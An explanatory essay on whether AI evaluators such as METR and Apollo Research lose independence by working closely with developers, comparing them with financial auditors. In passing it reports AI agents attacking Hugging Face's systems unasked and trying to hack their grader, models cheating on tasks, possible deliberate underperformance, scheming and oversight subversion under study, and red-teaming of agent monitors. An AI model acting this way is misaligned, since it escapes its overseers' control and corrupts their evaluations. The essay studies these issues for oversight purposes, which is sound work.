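# Does collaborating with AI developers compromise the independence of their evaluators?

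## Who tests frontier AI models and what independence means in auditing

A third-party AI evaluator is an organisation, separate from the developer, that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety claims. Most of this work concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities, signs that a model acts against its developer's intentions, and gaps in the safeguards around it. They publish some or all of their findings, which readers have little means of checking.

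These evaluators usually depend on developers for access to models before release. Some also do joint research with company staff, and many return to test the developer's later models. Researchers have only recently begun to ask whether these ties bias what AI evaluators find and publish, but a similar question has long been studied in accounting. A company normally chooses and pays the firm that audits its accounts, and researchers have spent decades trying to measure how closeness between the two affects the audit. Some argue that it gives auditors better knowledge of the client, and others that it makes them less independent.

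### The evaluators and their work

The most prominent evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. It studies AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, to learn whether developers are on track to lose control of them. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and became a separate organisation in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. Donors fund METR, and it has accepted no money from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free tokens from them. Tokens are the units developers use to meter the use of their models.

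Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Transluce investigates AI behaviour and how well existing tests capture it. Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes.

"Auditor" is a loose word for any of these evaluators, and METR has said in the past that it did not claim to have audited anything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "auditing" for rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. The paper describes four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest, where the outsider relies most on what the company provides. It adds that developers usually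 grant access through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, so this is partly the evaluators' own account of their position.

The longest-running form of this work is testing a single model, often shortly before its release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR marks twelve of them "partnership" and three "no company involvement". Those three cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese model families that anyone can download. The list includes no evaluation of an OpenAI or Anthropic model without company involvement. It marks the September 2026 test of Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, as a partnership, while METR's summary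 elsewhere describes the same test as "independent", and both words may be accurate because they describe different aspects of the test.

Testing a model just before release has known weaknesses. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise long before release, while the company is still using the model internally. Safety also depends heavily on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use. And models can increasingly tell when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. Apollo was by then taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but readers don't have to take its word for any of the three points.

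Evaluators also review companies' own risk reports. The developer explains why it believes its models are acceptably safe, and the evaluator examines the argument with access to non-public evidence. For a review that METR published in October 2025, Anthropic supplied existing internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. METR published five reviews of Anthropic risk reports, or sections of them, between October 2025 and November 2026.

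Evaluators can be blunt about a developer's work. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's section on the risks of automated research, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it said a survey of model use was weak evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. In separate exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI, outside staff spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that monitor such agents, and found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

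Evaluators also investigate incidents. In 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to, and tried to hack into the program that graded their performance. METR investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated. Outside investigators need to get the agents' records from the company whose failure they are investigating.

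Embedded evaluation is the newest form. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) describes it as work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to the people who make them. Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

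### The announcements of autumn 2026

Embedding outside evaluators in AI companies went from proposal to practice in about two months. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 12 September that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company in an essay to "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of outside evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked them to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day.

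On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories agreed to establish internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. In early December, the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the month, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

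Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six members, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes independence among its expectations of evaluators, who should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It is awkward to ask for operational independence from people who work in the developer's offices on the developer's machines.

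OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four outside groups, whose assignments differ a good deal.

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting oversight, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
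- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed.
- According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing the company's internal alignment evaluations, its tests for behaviour such as deception.
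- Goodfire will analyse model internals, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the pilot falls short of the "employee level" access Altman had promised. He thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

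The terms that Apollo published, which Mowshowitz quotes, limit what Apollo can publish about its evaluations. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

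In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), listing embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. For now, all of these arrangements depend on a company's consent.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants use "independence" in two senses. Independence in fact, which their international ethics code calls independence of mind, means that ties to the client do not affect the auditor's judgement. Independence in appearance means that a reasonable and informed outsider would believe that they do not affect it.

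An auditor can be independent in mind but not in appearance, or in appearance but not in mind. An auditor whose sister runs the client's finance department may judge the accounts rigorously, but investors still shouldn't rely on that. Another auditor with no visible tie to the client may be slanting every opinion in its favour in the hope of a job there. The profession regulates appearance partly because nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind, and partly because even a correct audit is of little use if nobody believes it.

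Much of the dispute over AI evaluators conflates independence in appearance with independence in fact. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR is "not meaningfully independent", and noted that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted. This is a serious objection about appearance but much weaker evidence about fact, since Gyges does not identify a METR finding that was softer than the evidence warranted. Gyges also praises METR's candour.

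The accountants' code, which the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants maintains, sorts the things that can damage independence into five threats.

A self-interest threat arises when a financial or other stake could sway someone's judgement. METR's free tokens are a modest example, because without them METR would have to pay for the computation or do less research. A self-review threat arises when people must judge work they helped to produce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo had earlier worked with OpenAI to stress-test training methods meant to prevent scheming. One of Apollo's tasks in the new pilot is to judge whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert oversight.

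The advocacy threat arises when an auditor promotes a client's cause so far that its objectivity suffers. An evaluator would face this threat if it lobbied on Anthropic's behalf for the legislation Amodei outlined and then graded Anthropic's compliance with it.

Familiarity is the threat that a long or close relationship will make an auditor too sympathetic or trusting. In a passage Gyges quotes, METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Intimidation is real or perceived pressure that deters an auditor from acting objectively. Gyges points out that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. An evaluator who has to wonder whether a harsh report will end the arrangement faces this threat even if nobody at the company has hinted that it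 would.

Under the code, accountants must identify each threat to their independence, judge how serious it is, and then remove the cause, apply a safeguard or turn down the work. A threat therefore does not automatically disqualify them. The code leaves open how much damage a given tie does, and judging that requires some idea of what a good audit is.

### Detection times reporting

The definition most audit researchers start from is Linda DeAngelo's, in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981). She defined the quality of an audit as the probability, as the market assesses it, that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. One can write this as a product:

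audit quality = P(detect) × P(report, given detection)

An auditor's chance of detecting a problem depends on skill, effort and access. DeAngelo measured an auditor's independence from a client by the probability that the auditor would report a problem once it was found. Separating these two parts of audit quality matters for AI evaluators because working closely with a developer could plausibly make them more likely to find problems but less likely to report them.

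A hypothetical example shows how better access can outweigh less candid reporting. Suppose a distant evaluator, with access only to the finished model, detects 40% of the serious problems and reports 95% of those, so the public learns of 38% (0.40 × 0.95). A close collaborator, with access to training records and staff, detects 70%. To match the distant evaluator, it must report about 54% of what it finds (0.38 ÷ 0.70). If it reports 90%, the public learns of 63% of the problems. If it reports 50%, the public learns of 35%, slightly less than from the distant evaluator. The collaborator can therefore withhold many of its findings and still inform the public better, but this result depends on the assumed increase in detection from 40% to 70%. If closeness raised detection only to 45%, the collaborator would need to report more than 84% of what it finds.

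Multiplying detection by reporting counts all problems as equal, but a compromised evaluator would probably not suppress findings at random. Suppose there are 100 problems, ten of them grave. The close collaborator detects 63 ordinary problems and seven grave ones, then reports all the ordinary ones and withholds all the grave ones. Its reporting rate is still 90% and its score is still 0.63, while the distant evaluator would on average have reported about four of the grave problems. The formula also ignores false alarms, which an evaluator anxious to look tough can produce in large numbers. The two terms are not fully separate either, because an evaluator who would rather not find a problem may stop looking early, and that bias shows up as poor detection.

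### How researchers measure what they cannot see

Nobody observes either probability directly. Calculating the share of problems an auditor detected would require a list of all the problems, which doesn't exist. Audit researchers therefore rely on proxies, three of which recur throughout the literature.

A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published. If the error was material, the auditor either missed it or let it pass, so frequent restatements among an audit firm's clients suggest poor audits. But restatements are rare and happen only when someone catches the error, so a lax auditor may have none if its clients are lucky or hide their errors well. Restatements can also result from good auditing, since a vigilant auditor may insist on correcting last year's mistake.

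Discretionary accruals can be estimated for far more companies. Accruals are the part of reported profit that does not come from cash received or paid in the period, such as revenue booked before the customer pays. They require judgement, which gives managers room to make results look better. A common method, based on a model Jennifer Jones published in 1991, predicts a company's normal accruals from the change in its revenue and the size of its property, plant and equipment, and treats the remainder as discretionary. A large remainder suggests that managers inflated profit and the auditor allowed it. But fast growth or an unusual year can also produce a large remainder, because it includes everything the model fails to explain. The remainder also reflects the managers' conduct at least as much as the auditor's.

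A going-concern opinion is an auditor's public warning of substantial doubt that the client can stay in business over roughly the next year. Clients hate receiving one, so an auditor's willingness to issue it is the closest of the three measures to DeAngelo's reporting term. But it applies only to companies in financial trouble, which are an unrepresentative minority. Many companies that receive the warning also survive, so a higher rate of warnings may reflect auditors' fear of being blamed later as easily as their independence.

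These flaws matter less when several measures agree, and accounting researchers can compare measures across the thousands of companies that publish audited accounts every year. In AI evaluation, a handful of organisations have published only a few dozen reports on a handful of developers. The nearest equivalent to a restatement would be an incident that exposes a problem an evaluator had cleared, and even then it may be unclear whether the evaluator missed the problem, kept quiet about it, or lacked the access to find it. Most statistical evidence on how closeness affects candour therefore has to come from accounting, and it may not apply to AI evaluation.

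### The worry as an argument

Put as carefully as possible, the case that collaboration compromises evaluators has four premises.

1. The developer controls something the evaluator values.
2. An unwelcome finding puts that thing at risk.
3. The evaluator adjusts what it looks for, concludes or publishes in response, knowingly or not.
4. Readers cannot see the adjustment.

If all four hold, published evaluations are more favourable than the evidence warrants, and readers have no way to correct for it.

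Developers clearly control things evaluators value, including access, free tokens and staff time. It is less clear whether evaluators risk losing these by reporting unwelcome findings. METR publicly faulted Anthropic's risk report in May 2026, and in October Anthropic gave METR more access than it had ever had. This is only weak evidence that criticism doesn't put access at risk, because Amodei had by then named METR in a public pledge, which would have made dropping it embarrassing. METR had also criticised the reasoning in a report, which harms a company less than a finding that delays a product.

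Evaluators could adjust their judgments in a developer's favor without lying. They have the most room to do so unconsciously when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is in this field. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain. An evaluator who gives the developer the benefit of the doubt in such a case breaks no rule and may not notice doing it.

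In the same assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they cannot tell whether METR weighed that evidence fairly.

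Independence in appearance is at risk as soon as an informed outsider finds the argument plausible. Independence in fact fails only if evaluators adjust their findings, and decades of audit data are most useful for testing that premise. Even if the argument is sound, it does not address DeAngelo's other term, the probability of finding a problem. An evaluator that softens some of its findings can still tell the public more than a distant one if working closely with the developer lets it find much more.

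## What evaluators learn by working closely with a developer

Auditors accused of being too close to a client often reply that they learn things from working closely that an outsider would miss. If they are right, closeness raises the first of DeAngelo's two probabilities, the chance of detecting a problem. AI evaluators now make much the same argument, and its strength depends on where the extra knowledge comes from.

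### Knowledge spillover

An evaluator that does other work for a client may learn things that make its evaluation of that client better or cheaper. This is called knowledge spillover. For example, an audit firm that installs a company's stock-control software may learn which warehouse records its deliveries late, and its auditors may then check that warehouse first.

A spillover in cost means that one firm can do both jobs for less than two separate firms could:

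C(evaluation and other work) < C(evaluation) + C(other work)

A spillover in quality means that the other work makes the same evaluator more likely to find a problem:

P(detect, given access, skill and other work) > P(detect, given the same access and skill alone)

The second formula holds access and skill fixed because both can improve an evaluation even if the evaluator does no other work with the developer. Access is whatever the developer provides for the evaluation, such as documents and logins, and it would help an evaluator new to the company too. Skill is the general expertise an evaluator brings to any client, such as knowing how models game tests. A government that wants better evaluations can require developers to grant access and can pay for experts, so only spillover gives it a reason to let evaluators do other work with the companies they judge.

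METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, provides a small, direct example. Anthropic had relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and a staff survey, and METR had received some of it through other collaborations with the company. An access agreement could have supplied the same material, though. Joint work may also give evaluators tacit knowledge, such as which internal measurements the researchers trust, but it is still unknown how much that improves an AI evaluation.

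### Cheaper audits and better audits

In *Auditing, Consulting, and Auditor Independence* (1984), Dan Simunic looked for spillovers by comparing the audit fees that a sample of US public companies paid in the 1970s. Companies that bought consulting from their auditor paid significantly more for their audits than those that did not, even after he allowed for differences such as size, though one might expect a spillover to make audits cheaper.

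He still thought the result consistent with a spillover, because the total bill depends on the number of hours as well as the hourly price. If the consulting work cuts the price of an hour of auditing from $100 to $90, and the client responds by buying 1,200 hours instead of 1,000, the bill rises from $100,000 to $108,000 even though auditing has become cheaper. This explanation requires clients to buy much more auditing when the price falls a little, which is debatable because the law obliges them to buy it.

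A more mundane explanation is that companies hire consultants when they are merging or reorganising, which also makes them take longer to audit. When Whisenant, Sankaraguruswamy and Raghunandan allowed each fee to influence the other, in *Evidence on the Joint Determination of Audit and Non-Audit Fees* (2003), the association between the two fees disappeared. Simunic's finding is therefore weak evidence of a spillover in cost, and it isn't evidence about quality, because a higher audit fee may pay for more checking or add to the auditor's profit.

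In *Auditor-Provided Nonaudit Services and Audit Effectiveness and Efficiency* (2012), Robert Knechel and Divesh Sharma studied the audit report lag, which is the number of days between the end of a company's financial year and the date of the auditor's report. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred US auditors from selling many other services to audit clients, companies that paid their auditor more for such services tended to have shorter lags. One would expect this if the auditors already knew those companies well.

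But an auditor could also finish early by asking fewer awkward questions. Knechel and Sharma therefore checked proxies for audit quality and found no sign that the faster audits were worse. This makes efficiency the likelier explanation, though the proxies are crude enough to miss a modest decline. At best, the study shows that auditors reached the same quality sooner, not that they caught more problems.

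The best evidence on quality comes from Cristi Gleason and Lillian Mills's *Do Auditor-Provided Tax Services Improve the Estimate of Tax Reserves?* (2011). A tax reserve is the amount a company sets aside for disputes it expects to lose with the tax authority. Gleason and Mills used confidential US tax data to compare the reserves with what the disputes eventually cost. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor made better estimates.

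Unlike fees or delays, the eventual settlement is an external measure that neither the auditor nor the client controls, and AI evaluation has few such measures. But the companies chose whether to buy the services, so the buyers may simply have been more careful about tax. The finding also covers only the tax reserve, the line in the accounts most directly related to the other work. An auditor that has advised on a company's tax position knows how likely that position is to fail, but must then judge a reserve that depends on its own advice. The spillover was therefore greatest, or at least easiest to see, where the self-review threat was also greatest.

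Whether paid services lower audit quality overall is a separate question with a much larger literature. These three studies make it plausible that auditors learn something useful from other work, but the benefit is mostly savings. They provide no evidence of a gain close to the rise from 40% to 70% detection that would let a close evaluator withhold many findings and still inform the public better.

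### Why shallow access misleads in both directions

AI evaluators have less access than auditors, who have a legal right to see a client's books. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators mostly get black-box access, which means they can question the model and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning, but cannot look inside it. They also tend to get days instead of weeks for testing. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in 2025.

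Limited access produces false negatives, which are dangers that go undetected. A model may refuse to help with a cyberattack because of safeguards that an attacker could later remove, so the evaluator wrongly concludes that the model can't help. Developers can fix this by supplying a version that doesn't refuse. Limits on the number of queries also cause false negatives. If a model does something dangerous in one attempt out of twenty, an evaluator limited to twenty attempts has a 36% chance of never seeing it (0.95²⁰). With a hundred attempts, the chance falls below 1%.

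False positives are the opposite mistake, in which evaluators overestimate a model's dangerous abilities. A high score on a hacking test may mean the model can hack, or that the answers were in its training data. An evaluator who knows nothing about the training data can't tell which. More time helps here too, because evaluators can repeat a test that gave a surprising result and fix faults in their own set-up.

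When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had to consider whether the model was underperforming on purpose, which would hide a danger, or cheating, which could earn it credit for tasks it couldn't do. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an automated review of the model's reasoning helped METR judge deliberate underperformance unlikely and found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. METR had to rely on OpenAI to answer honestly, but without those answers it would have had to guess.

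Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. Each of their three access levels combines the first two.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: questions and answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in ability |
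| AL3 | White-box: full internals, and the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The levels are meant to define the "appropriate" access for outside evaluators that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires but doesn't specify. The paper is a review of existing practice and literature, so it makes a good case that more access helps evaluators find more dangers, but it doesn't estimate how many more an AL3 evaluator would find than an AL1 evaluator.

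It is also an argument for access, and an evaluator who has never worked with the developer could be given AL3 access. When Charnock and colleagues mention knowledge that evaluators carry from one job to another, they treat it as a danger, because an evaluator who reviews several companies could inadvertently pass tacit knowledge about one developer's systems to its rivals. A developer may see any such spillover as a leak, which gives it a reason to keep evaluators at a distance even when it has nothing embarrassing to hide.

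### What only an insider can test

More access to a model doesn't help evaluators assess risks that lie outside the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside tests have used an API, a connection through which a program sends requests to the model. Evaluators can't learn through an API whether anyone reads the alerts from a company's monitors, because that depends on live infrastructure and staff habits.

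Working inside a developer also lets evaluators change course quickly. After an odd result, an embedded evaluator can ask the engineer who built the system and run another test that afternoon, while a remote one may have to negotiate for each new document. Developers also benefit, because sensitive material never has to leave the building. If an incident occurs, evaluators who already know the systems can start work at once. This last benefit looks like knowledge spillover, or something near it, since the evaluators apply what they learned in earlier work.

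The early trials were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and covered only part of the system. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Their view of what had happened was still more limited than an employee's. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

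### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest test so far concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said publicly in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe the research was twice as fast as it would be without AI.

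A factor of two matters because it is part of the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's own safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets that threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of the acceleration and a review of what the August report had claimed about it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) outlines the work. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews with staff. As usual, METR took no payment but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data.

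METR called the access Anthropic gave it unprecedented. In a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR lists measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, and Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up in AI R&D. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds staffing data and employee surveys.

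Even a team working inside the company could examine only what Anthropic continued to agree to show it. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached any conclusion about this, so there was no finding to suppress.

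Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The published part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. In METR's main analysis, the index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

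That interval is too narrow because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, such as those about how question difficulty is distributed, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

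METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but said this was substantially uncertain. In informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system, employees reported on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about twelve times faster at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. This is at least a small sign that eleven weeks among enthusiastic employees had not made the team credulous.

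### The August report and its private version

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July had been low. But it said those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR could read a private version of the August report, which differed in tone from the public one. The public version described research as faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, Brinsa reports, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than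 two". The public wording was accurate about the central estimate, but it made the acceleration seem lower, and the estimate more certain, than Anthropic believed.

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence but not METR's highest-level conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. METR reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and wrote that readers would have to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

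Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

METR had reviewed another section of the same August report two weeks earlier, with much less access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, yet it redacted nothing. The November team saw far more but could publish a smaller share of it. Some of this tradeoff is probably unavoidable, because the evidence most useful for judging a company's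 progress is often what its competitors would most like to have.

### How far the case supports collaboration

Working closely with the developer clearly helped METR notice the gap between the public and private wording, which no outsider could have seen without the private version. The benefit to the main estimate is harder to judge. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had already published a figure of about 1.7 with an earlier model, and that adding newer internal models raised it to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Including the internal models made a lasting change more plausible. Whatever else METR learned is mostly in the redacted evidence.

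Nearly all of this came from access. METR had already reviewed several Anthropic risk reports and attacked the company's monitoring system, and that experience probably helped. But nobody tested whether it did by giving an equally skilled team with no history at Anthropic the same documents and interviews.

The case is encouraging but limited evidence that evaluators who work closely with a developer will still report problems, since a thoroughly captured evaluator would not have criticized Anthropic as METR did. METR said publicly that Anthropic's report had understated an important risk indicator, and Anthropic allowed the criticism to be published. METR had also found the February version of the same section inadequate, so this was its second published criticism of how Anthropic argued about automated research.

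Anthropic had much less reason to dislike the finding of twofold acceleration. Amodei had been warning since September that AI was increasingly building its successors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which rapid progress was unlikely to hurt. In a securities filing that week, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's criticism of the August report was sharper, but the dispute was over whether the figure was "roughly two" or "less than two", and METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk had been low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded evaluator concludes that a model is too dangerous to release.

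The team's change of mind also has two possible explanations. Mowshowitz says that METR's people had not expected substantial acceleration. The evidence may have persuaded them, which is how an investigation should work, or eleven weeks with colleagues who already believed in the acceleration may have made ambiguous data look clearer than it was. The team's treatment of the staff polls supports the first explanation, but the evidence that would settle the question is redacted.

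### Two objections to relying on what insiders see

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states one objection. A company can give evaluators badges, laptops and many documents, then announce that outsiders have examined it, without showing the public whether its models are safe. Access has value only if evaluators ask a question that could have an unfavourable answer, get what they need to answer it, and publish enough for others to judge the result.

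This objection is right and a good reason to ignore press releases about access. It applies less to METR's assessment, because METR asked a definite question, gave a number and listed several ways the number might be wrong. It applies fully to the compute check that Anthropic dropped, since access to everything else produced no finding there.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, raises a more fundamental problem. She argues that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too immature for ordinary auditing. Companies make claims too vague to verify, and there are no settled methods for testing them. The field first needs much more public evidence, from which developers and outside scientists could work out shared safety standards. If evaluators investigate a company and publish only an overall verdict, other developers learn too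 little to copy what worked, and outsiders can't tell whether the investigation was good or merely friendly to the company.

Cotra's standard is that outside scientists may have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. METR's November assessment falls short of this because its published estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, and the team settled near two partly because of evidence that nobody else can evaluate.

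Anthropic argues that some information would help malicious actors or competitors, so deep access for a few trusted people is the alternative to telling the public nothing. Withholding information from competitors serves Anthropic's interests, but there is also a safety reason for it. If METR is right that AI research is accelerating dangerously, a detailed account of how Anthropic sped up its research could lead other companies to do the same. But a developer could use the same argument to justify redacting almost anything it finds inconvenient, and readers can't tell when a company is stretching it. Cotra accepts that some redaction is inevitable, and that METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident left out the prompts and code used in its analysis.

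The public part of the November assessment was still useful. Cotra, who had not worked on it or seen the unredacted version, concluded from the published text that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. As a colleague of the team, she is an unusually well-prepared and sympathetic reader, but anyone can compare the published estimates with the published policy and disagree with her.

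People outside METR could check the evidence without it being made public. A second evaluator could work through the same material and report whether it reached the same conclusion. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should want the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Either approach would test METR's judgement without revealing the evidence to Anthropic's rivals. But private checks would do little for Cotra's larger aim, because engineers at other companies can't build a safety standard from evidence they aren't allowed to read.

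## Dependence on the developer for future access

METR needed Anthropic's consent for everything it saw while assessing the company's research, and it will need that consent again next time. Even an evaluator that takes no fee depends on the developer for access to the next unreleased model, and usually also for free tokens, internal data and staff time. A developer that dislikes a report can answer the evaluator's next request more slowly, without disputing the report.

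Donations remove only part of this dependence. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That would pay for many tokens from released models, but unreleased models are not for sale, so evaluators still need developers to give them access.

### Future profits as a source of pressure

Linda DeAngelo analyzed auditors' dependence on their clients in *Auditor Independence, 'Low Balling', and Disclosure Regulation* (1981). An auditor new to a client has to learn its systems, and the client has to spend time explaining them. The incumbent can then do later audits more cheaply than a newcomer, so it can charge somewhat more than the work costs. This surplus, which economists call a quasi-rent, is the fee minus the costs the auditor would avoid by dropping the client, including what its staff could earn elsewhere. The auditor earns it only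 while it keeps the client, so it has a reason to avoid being dismissed.

DeAngelo was explaining low-balling, or bidding below cost for the first year's audit. Regulators feared that the discount itself made auditors beholden to clients. She replied that the auditor cannot recover the first-year loss, whatever it later reports. The threat to independence comes from the profits auditors expect in later years, which are also why they offer the discount.

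The pressure on a single report can be written as a probability times a present value:

cost of candour = p × [π/(1 + r) + π/(1 + r)² + … + π/(1 + r)ⁿ]

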